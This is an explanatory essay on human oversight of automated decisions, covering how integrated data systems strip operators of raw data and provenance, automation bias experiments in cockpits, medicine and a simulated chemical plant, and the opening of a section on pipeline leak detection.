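# Human oversight of automated decisions: why integrated data systems make it hard for operators to question machine conclusions

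## What an operator needs in order to question a machine

Human oversight of automated decisions means assigning a person to check a computer system's conclusions and step in when one is wrong. Pipeline companies, banks, welfare agencies and armed forces rely on it, and the European Union's AI Act will require it for high-risk systems. The person assigned, called the operator, may accept, question or reject the system's output.

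Zuboff (1981), in *Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work*, describes a bank's regional auditor who used to travel to the branches, talk to the staff and examine the books. Then the bank began sending the branches' figures straight to his screen. Control was quicker in some ways, he said, but "since there is nothing before you but numbers, more imagination is required." He had to build a mental picture of how the system worked. If a branch's total looked odd, he had the total in front of him but not the ledger or the clerk who kept it.

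The auditor was using an integrated data system, which merges data from several sources and gives users a combined result, such as an alarm, a balance, a score or a target. An automated decision is a conclusion that software reaches by applying rules or a statistical model to such data. It takes effect either at once or when an operator accepts it.

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. Experiments have measured how often it leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the system did not report it, as when control room staff overlook a fault because no alarm has sounded. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker stops a payment because of a computer match that the file on the desk shows to be false.

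Contestability is the practical ability to examine a system's conclusion, dispute it and have it changed. People affected by a decision need it too, but here the word means the operator's ability unless the text says otherwise. An override is the operator's decision to reject or change an output. Contestability requires more than the ability to override, because an operator may have that ability without any way of knowing when to use it.

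### From the source to the screen

In an invented but ordinary case, an operator monitors a tank of liquid at a distant, unattended site through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software that control-room staff use to monitor and control distant equipment. A sensor near the bottom of the tank measures pressure, and its electronics convert the pressure into a liquid level. The company's system merges that level with flow-meter readings and delivery records, calculates whether the quantities match, and shows the operator a single line that reads "Balance normal".

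Operators lose the raw readings first. A sensor's signal fluctuates, and software commonly averages it before passing it on. A stuck sensor produces a suspiciously flat trace, which a technician might notice in the raw signal but an operator looking at an hourly average will not. Automatic control can also hide a fault. Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants, that a controller which keeps correcting for a fault will "camouflage" it, so that no trend appears until the plant is beyond control.

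Merging data tends to strip out its provenance, the record of where each piece came from, how old it is and how it has been processed. When a communications link drops, a system may hold the last value it received or substitute an estimate. Unless the display marks the difference, a reading from four seconds ago looks the same as one from this morning. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, delayed or fragmented across systems. Merging fixes the fragmentation, which is a good reason to buy an integrated system, but it can make the hiding and the delay worse.

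Integrating data systems can also remove the second reading. Before the systems were merged, the level gauge and the delivery paperwork were separate records of the same liquid. Afterwards, the operator may have a balance, a trend chart and a map on three screens, all drawing on one database. The screens will match even when the database is wrong. An independent check needs a second source of evidence that does not share the first's data, equipment or software, so comparing these screens does not provide one.

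An operator also needs to know how the machine reached its conclusion. Zuboff argues that users who do not know how a system produced its information will find that information hard to challenge, especially without some experience of their own to judge it by. Bainbridge describes the same problem in the control room, where an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its sequence of decisions to see how far he agrees.

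Operators can often reject an output but cannot correct the faulty record behind it, so the system will produce the same output again. One office worker told Zuboff that getting a computer mistake corrected is "so much red tape. So you tend to let it go."

Finally, operators often lose the feedback that would tell them, after the decision, whether the output was right. An operator who sends a crew to the tank learns what the crew found, but one who accepts "Balance normal" usually hears nothing. Similarly, a caseworker who refuses an application may never learn that the applicant was entitled to the money. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the things that help people interpret what they see. Bainbridge goes further, arguing that people develop working knowledge of a process only by using that knowledge and getting feedback on how well it works.

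### Four conditions for effective oversight

Which of these losses matter depends on what oversight is for. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take its main purpose to be reducing risk. They consider an operator effective if and only if four conditions hold.

An operator has epistemic access when they have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They have to know roughly what the system is doing, what state it is in, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to, but this knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.

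Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the operator can disregard a ranking and report the problem to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or raising objections that the organisation ignores by default. A stop button that would halt a whole production line at great expense is still a real option, though an unattractive one.

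Self-control means the operator can choose any available course of action and carry it through. An operator can lose it through exhaustion or because the job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.

An operator has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests due weight. A personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the ranking software has duties that may conflict. Paperwork can also distort intentions, since an operator who must file a report after every override may let doubtful outputs pass.

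In the tank example, the operator mostly loses epistemic access, because she no longer has the raw readings, their provenance, the second reading or the later news. She also loses causal power, because she cannot correct the source. The conditions are all necessary, so more of one does not make up for the lack of another. If she has an override button beside "Balance normal" but not the information behind that conclusion, she has no basis for deciding whether to press it. A complete archive is also not enough if she may not act on what she reads.

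In this account, epistemic access, causal power and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so an operator who could neither see nor prevent an error is not morally responsible for it, even if the job description assigns them that responsibility. The paper warns against using this as a legal definition. *Don't blame me* (2026) offers some experimental support for the link. It reports that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. This is evidence about how people see their own part, and it does not show whether a real choice leads to fewer crashes.

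The weak point of the definition is the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is intentional, because different settings call for different amounts of knowledge and power, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. But a company could still claim that almost any screen gives sufficient access. Gaube and colleagues make the test more practical. They ask whether the right information is available, whether the person can detect it, and whether she interprets it correctly. They then ask whether she has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether she can intervene within the time and cost the situation allows.

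*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve articles on safety-critical systems, offers a still plainer list. Drawing on earlier work by Alonso and de la Puente, it proposes that users should be able to ask why the system took one action instead of another, when it succeeds or fails, when they can trust it, and how they can correct its errors. An operator can't answer any of these questions from the line "Balance normal".

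### Bainbridge on the tasks that remain

Knowledge and self-control also depend on skill and attention, and Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation weakens both. In her account, the designer sees the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

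Taking over from the machine demands more than average skill, because something is already wrong with the plant. But skill fades without use. In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. A former expert who has spent years monitoring an automated process may now be inexperienced. When he takes the controls and the plant responds oddly, he will struggle to tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his own action.

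The operator also lacks a picture of the current state of the process. Operators on manual plants came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only just been alerted to a problem by an alarm has to act on minimal information.

Vigilance experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Designers therefore use automatic alarm systems to do the monitoring, but Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm system malfunctions. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

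Bainbridge's most serious point is that a person asked to check the computer's decisions has an impossible task. The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions better than a person does. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in real time, so he can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, using the same judgement that the company had found inadequate. She concludes that if a person must follow the decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

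The paper bases its argument on scattered studies of process plants and cockpits, and it does not measure how much skill operators lose with a given amount of automation. "Impossible" applies only to an operator who has the same data as the computer and less time. An operator who has information the computer lacks, such as a telephone call from a person standing beside the tank, can catch an error without reproducing the calculation. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators did identify the errors of automated systems, though they call the overall research record mixed.

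Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. They cite research on experienced software developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code that passed its tests was correct. Because the agent wrote the plan, the plan is not an independent check on the agent. The work is a position paper, and they describe the evidence for lasting loss of skill among users of agents as still emerging.

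### Zuboff on the move from the plant floor to the screen

Bainbridge suspected that early automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Shoshana Zuboff watched that generation move from manual to automated work for her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine*. She studied three paper mills, a pharmaceutical company, a bank, an insurance company and a telecommunications company, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*.

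Mill workers had known the process through their senses, for example by feeling or smelling the pulp. After computerisation, they had to know it through patterns of data in a control system. *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, by Burton-Jones, quotes passages from Zuboff's book in which workers who could no longer see or touch their work described being "robbed of one's senses and plunged into darkness", and operators showed "a blunt mistrust of the electronic data". According to a Los Angeles Times review (1988), Zuboff calls work that relies on physical cues "action-centered" and work that turns raw computer data into useful knowledge "intellective".

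Physical cues helped workers question the machine because they did not come through the computer. A worker who had handled pulp for years could compare a number on the screen with how the pulp should feel at that reading, but a new recruit has only the number. In Zuboff's earlier fieldwork, a bank manager had likewise complained that new staff had no idea of the manual procedures, so they never saw or understood the processes behind their entries.

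Computers also record work in far more detail than anyone on the floor could observe, a capacity Zuboff called "informating". An operator who learns to use this record may come to understand the process better than the manager does, so Zuboff did not conclude that screens must leave workers ignorant. According to Burton-Jones's summary, managers often felt threatened by this and restricted what workers could learn. In one passage, Zuboff also traces disappointing results to operators' failure to explore the data they had. She calls these failures "sins of omission", meaning neglect of the data rather than the omission errors that come from automation bias.

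This evidence comes from observation and interviews, so it shows how people experienced the loss, not how many errors it caused. Burton-Jones examined 186 articles in leading information-systems journals that cite the book. He classed 153 of them as cursory and found it remarkable that such a highly cited theory had not been tested.

### What a second reading is worth

An invented example can quantify the value of information that does not pass through the computer. A system produces 10,000 yes-or-no conclusions, of which 200 are wrong. The operator has a second reading for each conclusion, and that reading is right 95% of the time when it relies on evidence independent of the system.

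If the second reading is fully independent, it will disagree with 95% of the 200 wrong conclusions (190) and 5% of the 9,800 right ones (490). If it instead copies the system's conclusion nine times in ten, because both usually draw on the same database, only the remaining tenth can produce a disagreement, and the counts fall to 19 and 49.

| | Independent reading | Reading that copies nine times in ten |
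|---|---|---|
| Disagrees with a wrong conclusion | 190 | 19 |
| Disagrees with a right conclusion | 490 | 49 |
| Agrees with a wrong conclusion | 10 | 181 |
| Agrees with a right conclusion | 9,310 | 9,751 |
| Chance of error when the two agree | about 0.1% | about 1.8% |
| Share of disagreements that are false leads | about 72% | about 72% |

Without a second reading, a conclusion has a 2% chance of being wrong. If an independent reading matches it, that chance falls to 10 in 9,320, or about 0.1%. If the mostly copied reading matches it, the chance falls only to 181 in 9,932, or about 1.8%, so the operator has learned almost nothing.

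The copied reading is nevertheless more accurate overall. It agrees with a right conclusion or disagrees with a wrong one 9,770 times in 10,000, against 9,500 for the independent reading. It also produces fewer disagreements, 68 instead of 680. A company that chose between them on accuracy, or on how rarely they interrupted staff, would choose the copy. An operator who doesn't know where the two readings came from cannot tell which column of the table applies to her.

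The last row shows the extra work that an independent reading creates. In both columns, about 72% of the disagreements are false leads, because right conclusions so greatly outnumber wrong ones that even a 5% error rate in rereading them produces more disagreements than the real errors do. Copying removes true and false warnings in the same proportion, so it doesn't change this share. With the independent reading, the operator must investigate 680 disagreements to find 190 errors, or between three and four for each error. If each disagreement takes ten minutes, that comes to about 113 hours. If each takes half a day, she will soon stop looking. A second reading is therefore useful only if she has a quick way to investigate, such as calling the site or checking the original document.

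In practice, the rate at which one reading copies another is seldom both known and constant, and errors come in clusters. When one faulty sensor feeds both readings, both will be wrong at the same time, so the operator can't rely on a difference between them to reveal the fault.

### Trusting too much, and doubting without a way to find out

An operator who trusts a machine too much either doesn't check the contrary evidence available or discounts it. Sterz and colleagues note that this is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational for the operator to focus on other tasks. If nothing bad happens for some time, this habit can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness".

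Other operators doubt the machine but have no practical way to resolve their doubts. Linda Winthrop, a bank data analyst in Zuboff's paper, had little or no trust in the system that supplied her figures. She kept parallel records and reworked most calculations by hand, so a report took her almost twice as long as it should have. Reworking the calculations could expose a mistake in the system's arithmetic but not a figure that was already wrong in the central data bank, because she would have started from the same figure. She needed the parallel records to catch that kind of error.

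At one bank branch, staff kept writing paper tickets after an on-line system had made them unnecessary, although top management tried to persuade them to stop. The operations manager asked, "How else can we be sure the system is correct?" The tickets would show whether the computer had changed or lost an entry, but not whether the clerk had misread the amount before writing it down.

Warnings about automation bias, or practice with deliberately faulty outputs, may help operators who trust a system too much. They do little for Winthrop, who was already suspicious and whose problem was how long each check took. If her employer had forbidden the parallel records, she would have had to pass on figures she doubted, and the system's log would have recorded the same acceptance as for a colleague who had no doubts. An investigator has to look outside the log to tell the two apart, and find out what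 other evidence the operator could have reached, how long it would have taken, and whether she had complained before.

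## Experiments on people who receive wrong machine advice

In these experiments, researchers give participants a wrong machine output and access to evidence against it, then count how many follow the output anyway. The researchers know the right answer, which operators at work usually do not. They also decide in advance what participants can check, whereas an accident investigator has to reconstruct what the operator could have checked.

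### Wrong advice in the cockpit

In a study by Mosier and colleagues (1992), pilots in a simulator had to deal with an engine fire. Some used an automated checklist with an instruction to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although cockpit instruments contradicted it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that three quarters of these pilots followed the checklist. Among pilots who used a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same error.

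If the two groups were otherwise alike, the second figure implies that about a third of the errors in the automated group would have happened anyway, and that the automated checklist caused the other two thirds.

Shutting down the wrong engine on a checklist's advice is an error of commission. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) also looked for errors of omission, in a simulated flight task that people performed with or without an imperfect computer aid. Participants with the aid missed events that it failed to report and followed recommendations that accurate instruments contradicted. Participants without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

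### Effort, attention and trust

Researchers disagree about why people neglect instruments they could easily read. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues proposed that people save mental effort by relying on the machine's output instead of searching for information themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka's group later found only a weak relationship between errors of commission and the belief that computers make better decisions than people. The same belief had strongly predicted compliance in the group's earlier work, where participants could easily get all the relevant data. Skitka's group concluded that vigilance and effort matter more than belief when evidence is harder to obtain.

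Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which in this field means poor monitoring of a machine that usually works. Complacency appears when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An operator who is steering, talking on the radio and watching an automated gauge will take attention from the gauge, because it seems to need the least. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias depends on similar processes, and that the two overlap because both result from how people allocate attention.

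Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Adding a second person is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems. The bias also varies with the system's design. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary of the review, it tends to be stronger when the system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the operator's analysis, and when the system doesn't indicate its confidence in each case.

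Competition between tasks cannot fully explain automation bias. In a 2017 review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera found the bias in people doing only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram with a computer's help.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. In the weak kind, a person follows the machine without consulting readily accessible evidence. In the strong kind, the person knows about the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak kind as plausibly a form of negligence and the strong kind as deference, in which the operator gives the machine's output more authority than her own reading of the evidence. The engine-fire percentages do not separate the two, because a pilot who never looked at the instruments and one who looked but dismissed them would both have shut down the wrong engine. The difference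 matters for any remedy, since a more prominent instrument may help the first pilot but will do little for the second.

### Heart sounds and an AI that stopped working

A recent medical experiment comes closer to separating inattention from deference, because half the participants had to examine the evidence and commit to an answer before they saw any advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers describe all 48 as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians, who practise under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors.

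The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand. The recordings came in four blocks of ten, always in the same order. The AI was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. Its early errors were mostly false alarms, in which it called a normal heart abnormal.

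Participants had the contrary evidence in front of them. They could replay each recording as often as they liked and saw two pictures of the sound, one tracing it over time and one breaking it down by frequency. A short note gave the patient's age group, the patient's sex, and the place on the chest where the recording was made. In the last block, the researchers took the sound and the pictures from different recordings to give participants a further sign that something had gone badly wrong.

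With the AI's advice, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants overrode 58% of the recommendations and agreed with 42%. The AI did not cause all of that agreement, since some participants would have misjudged some recordings on their own.

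The participants who judged first provide a measure of unassisted accuracy, which did not decline significantly from block to block. From the second block onwards, people with advice did better than the AI but worse than people judging without it. They thus corrected some of the AI's errors, but its advice also led them to make errors they would not have made alone. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, and participants would have matched it by accepting all its advice. They scored 81% because they also rejected some good advice.

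Half of all the recommendations the 48 participants saw were wrong, but after the experiment only six reported a decline in the AI's reliability without prompting. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the decline was hard for participants to notice during the task. It assumes that a participant working alone is right three times in four, and that her errors are independent of the AI's. The table shows how many times in ten recordings she should expect to disagree with the AI, and how often the AI will be right when they disagree.

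| AI accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten | Chance that the AI is right in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (the advertised figure) | 2.7 | 89% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 75% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 25% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 0% |

If she believes the advertised figure, she should give way in nearly every disagreement, because the AI is right in 89% of them. This policy is reasonable in the first block but bad from the second block on. Yet she sees disagreements rise only from about three in ten to four or five, which could easily be chance. Even seven or eight could mean either that the AI has broken down or that she is having a bad day, and she cannot tell which unless someone gives her the right answer for some of the recordings.

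The participants' ratings suggest that many of them chose the second explanation. In the group that judged first, confidence in those first judgements fell across the blocks, and sooner than trust in the AI did, although the judgements did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the machine, but they treat this as an exploratory finding that needs further testing. They add that hospitals and developers are better placed than an individual doctor to detect a failing system, because they can watch for shifts across many cases. The increase in the table from 3 disagreements in ten to 4.5 would be unmistakable over a thousand recordings.

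### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing procedures make people think a case through for themselves instead of simply accepting advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argued in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. But an earlier trial with medical students, cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), found that it did not reduce diagnostic error.

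Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned participants to two groups of 24. One group saw the AI's recommendation before hearing the recording. The other group listened first, gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers expected the second group to catch more of the AI's errors.

Judging before seeing the machine's advice did not improve people's performance. Across the whole experiment, the group that judged first and the group that saw the advice first performed about equally well. In the last block, where judging first should have helped most, the group that did so was right 52% of the time, against 65% for the other group. This does not establish that judging first does harm, because scores varied widely within each group and the gap of 12.5 percentage points is only about 1.75 times its standard error, which on its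 own falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Members of the second group had listened to the recording and committed to an answer, so inattention alone cannot explain why they followed the machine. By the last block, their final accuracy was below their unassisted accuracy, which means that on balance they were giving up correct answers for wrong ones. This result fits strong automation bias better than weak, though a participant who changed her answer because she believed the 96% figure was also reasoning sensibly from false information.

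Her first answer did not depend on the AI, so it exposed the disagreement, but she had no third source that could settle it. A doctor in a clinic could examine the patient, check other signs or ask a colleague. Schlicker and colleagues name the missing clinical information as a limitation of their study. Judging first might work better where people can try to resolve a disagreement.

### Estimating tumour cells

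When advice is a number, people can move their own estimate part of the way towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring if an initial piece of information, such as a machine's estimate, influences the final judgement more than it should. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for anchoring and automation bias among 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The participants first worked alone, then estimated the same images at least two weeks later with an AI's prediction beside them. In each round, they did half the images under time pressure.

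Rosbach and colleagues found that AI made experts more accurate overall. They counted automation bias only when wrong AI advice overturned an expert's correct first estimate, and they put the rate at about 7%. In these cases, the evidence against the advice was the image itself, which the expert had already read correctly. An earlier review of medical studies had found rates between 6% and 11% using the same kind of measure.

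This count leaves out cases where the expert was wrong at first and bad advice confirmed or worsened the mistake. It may also be too high, because everyone's second reading came with advice, and some of the changes could be ordinary variation between two readings of the same image two weeks apart. For both reasons, the 7% is not comparable with the 42% of wrong recommendations that participants in the heart-sound study accepted in the last block. The 42% includes mistakes that people would have made alone, and all the advice in that block was wrong.

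To measure anchoring, researchers commonly use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI predicts 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. Rosbach and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that treats the final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's own estimate and the AI's. The AI's prediction had nearly as much influence as the expert's first estimate. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, though the expert's own estimate still counted for slightly more.

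Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway towards a recommendation is generally rational when the advice is well intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, so by this measure they usually use too little of it. The danger is in giving a wrong prediction the same weight as a right one. If the true figure in the example is 40%, the expert has added an error of ten percentage points to a correct estimate.

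Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent in this study, but the affected estimates were further from the truth. Experts relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or were more confident in their own unassisted estimates, but they relied on it more if they felt more confident while using it. An operator's confidence therefore doesn't reliably show whether she has checked the output, since it may come from her own reading or from seeing that the machine's output matches it.

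### An AI adviser in a simulated chemical plant

In a control room, unlike in image reading, the situation keeps changing while the operator thinks. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 volunteers on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, a few were staff members, and their average age was 25. The experiment compared kinds of support and did not deliberately give wrong advice, so it cannot measure the rate of automation bias. It shows how people use a machine adviser when they can also consult alarms, procedures and plant diagrams.

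The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 23 and gave each group more support than the one before. Everyone faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed and the backup started slowly, so the participant also had to regulate a pump. In the third, a fault in the cooling system threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. The participant could not repair it from the control room and had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a field worker could fix it.

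Amazu and colleagues analysed data from 87 participants and compared each group with the one before it.

| Group | Support | Participants analysed | First two faults, compared with previous group | Reactor fault, compared with previous group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unranked alarms, paper procedures | 22 | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| 2 | Alarms ranked by priority, paper procedures | 23 | Few differences | Fewer failures |
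| 3 | Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures | 21 | Faster response to the first fault | No significant change in failures |
| 4 | Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures, AI adviser | 21 | Faster reaction and recovery, better overall performance | More alarms acknowledged, little other change |

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), another paper on the simulator, describes the adviser's panel, which showed a short version of the procedure to follow and the root cause of the predicted failure, even before an alarm sounded. Participants had to acknowledge a suggestion before they followed it.

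With the first two faults, participants who received this early warning from the adviser reacted and recovered faster and had fewer alarms to deal with. With the second fault, they also set the pump more accurately, and the consequences for the tank were less serious. But the proportion of participants who failed outright did not differ significantly between groups 3 and 4 for any of the three faults.

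For the reactor fault, the adviser made almost no measurable difference. Ranking the alarms by priority, a far simpler form of support, was the only change that significantly reduced failures. That result could be due to chance, because the researchers ran nearly a hundred comparisons between neighbouring groups, and about five would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. The adviser's effects on speed were much stronger statistically and are unlikely to be due to chance.

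*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reports that the adviser also reduced mental workload. It adds that situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what the plant is doing and what will happen next, may decline as people become too dependent on the adviser. Bainbridge had warned that an operator who takes over in an emergency needs this understanding of the process. An adviser that handles easy faults well could therefore leave its user less prepared for a hard one, but a session with one hour of training and one hour of faults is too short to show whether this happens.

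In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) observed that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI's suggestions. Some used the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow the full procedure. Several did not notice its suggestions at first, and others skipped crucial steps while using it.

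Some participants tried to follow the AI and the on-screen procedure together, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Yet the AI's steps were similar to the standard procedure, but much shorter and adapted to the current situation. The apparent conflict was therefore mostly a difference in presentation and was little evidence of whether the AI was right. Agreement would have been equally weak evidence, because the two were not independent checks on each other. To find out whether a suggestion was working, participants had to watch how the pressure or temperature responded.

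Participants in the simulator also made errors unrelated to excessive trust in a machine. During the reactor fault, a supervisor gave them good advice to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none fully followed it because other alarms kept distracting them. One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a diagram, because both buttons were blue.

### How strong the effect is among experts

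Results so far suggest that automation bias is common but varies greatly in size. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis across several medical fields, in which Lyell and Coiera found that wrong computer advice made incorrect clinical judgements 26% more likely. Some researchers have found little or no effect, and the disagreement is partly about who takes part in the experiments.

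*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The count is approximate because the list of nine repeats one reference and the breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Five of the studies that found bias recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and gave them problems in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them work unlike their own. The remaining three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker effects. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

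Ziadeh and Knoche infer that much of the reported bias comes from participants who have no reason to check the machine's advice. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, and accepting every recommendation is the fastest way to finish. If this is right, much of the laboratory evidence describes unmotivated participants, and experienced operators with real responsibility would do considerably better.

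The comparison alone cannot establish this, because the studies differ in more than their participants. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a present condition and encourages reliance on the machine. Experiments that found no bias may also have had too few participants to detect a moderate effect. Seven studies tested experts on realistic tasks, and three of them found some bias, so the survey supports a smaller effect among experts but not the absence of one.

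Studies of experts give mixed results on whether experience helps. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which wrong computer recommendations significantly reduced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms at every level of experience. The less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the recommendations. In the pathology study, greater experience was also associated with less reliance. But in a 1998 cockpit study, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones, and in the heart-sound study, experience made no difference to the results.

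Experience may have two effects that together explain these differing results. It makes people better at interpreting the evidence themselves, which helps them reject a wrong recommendation that they are examining. It can also teach them that the system usually reports problems, which makes them less likely to look when it reports nothing. The radiologists and pathologists were examining recommendations, whereas the pilots who missed events had received no alert. No experiment described here varied the two effects separately, so this explanation is a conjecture. If it is right, an expert who is good at rejecting bad advice may still miss a problem that produces no alarm.

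The heart-sound study suggests that expertise offers limited protection against wrong machine advice. Its participants had medical training and did a recognisable medical task, yet they performed worse with bad advice than they did unassisted. But more than a third were students, nearly half had no professional experience, and they judged recordings without a patient present.

People also make the opposite error of rejecting correct advice. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research on algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake stop using it even though it outperforms them. The same person can make both errors, as happened in the heart-sound study. A company that measures only how often its staff override a system therefore cannot tell whether they are too trusting or too suspicious. It also needs to know which overrides were right.

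### What laboratory experiments cannot show

Most of the machines in these experiments failed far more often than a working system would. Researchers raise the error rate because they cannot learn much about how people respond to errors they never see. In the heart-sound study, 48 people each saw 40 recommendations, half of them wrong. Had the AI been wrong only 2% of the time, the whole experiment would have produced about 38 errors in 1,920 recommendations, fewer than one per participant.

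When a machine errs often in an experiment, participants have more chances to become suspicious. Schlicker and colleagues expect that long use of an accurate AI at work will increase people's trust in it and weaken their diagnostic skill. Laboratory results therefore probably understate how often people at work would miss a rare failure.

Low stakes may make experiments overstate how often people accept wrong machine advice. A volunteer in a simulator harms nobody by accepting a wrong answer, while a doctor or a plant operator may check more carefully because a mistake could hurt someone. But a volunteer also has no queue of waiting patients, no manager who counts delays and no form to fill in after an override. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make oversight harder in practice. Because some of these differences could raise the error rate and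 others could lower it, no simple adjustment can convert a laboratory percentage into an error rate for a real control room.

Another difference is that the researchers know the right answer. Schlicker and colleagues could score each judgement because they had the expert diagnosis for every recording, and Mosier's group knew which engine was on fire. An organisation without this information cannot calculate how many errors its operators caught.

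Most of these experiments also give participants access to accurate evidence against the machine, which an integrated data system may have removed. Jovchevski and colleagues make such evidence part of the definition of automation bias. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction despite visible discrepancies on his instruments may show automation bias, but a pilot with no contrary evidence available does not. They also exclude errors that occur because an employer has given the operator an unreasonable workload.

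## Three oil pipeline leaks that controllers did not act on

In three American pipeline accidents between 2010 and 2023, operators, whom the industry calls controllers, doubted or misread correct signs of a leak from their equipment for between 11 and 17 hours. Two of the control rooms received repeated leak alarms. The third had figures that showed a loss of oil, but no alarm to draw attention to them. In most of the experiments above, people made the opposite mistake and followed a machine that was wrong.

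### How software detects a leak

Most of a pipeline lies underground or underwater, so companies look for leaks partly by bookkeeping. Meters measure how much oil enters at one end and how much leaves at the other, and software calculates whether any is missing:

imbalance = volume in − volume out − increase in the volume held in the pipe

The last term matters because a pipe under higher pressure holds slightly more oil. No meter measures the amount of oil in the pipe directly, so the software estimates it from pressure and temperature. Apart from measurement error, the imbalance stays close to zero unless the pipe leaks, in which case it grows for as long as the leak lasts.

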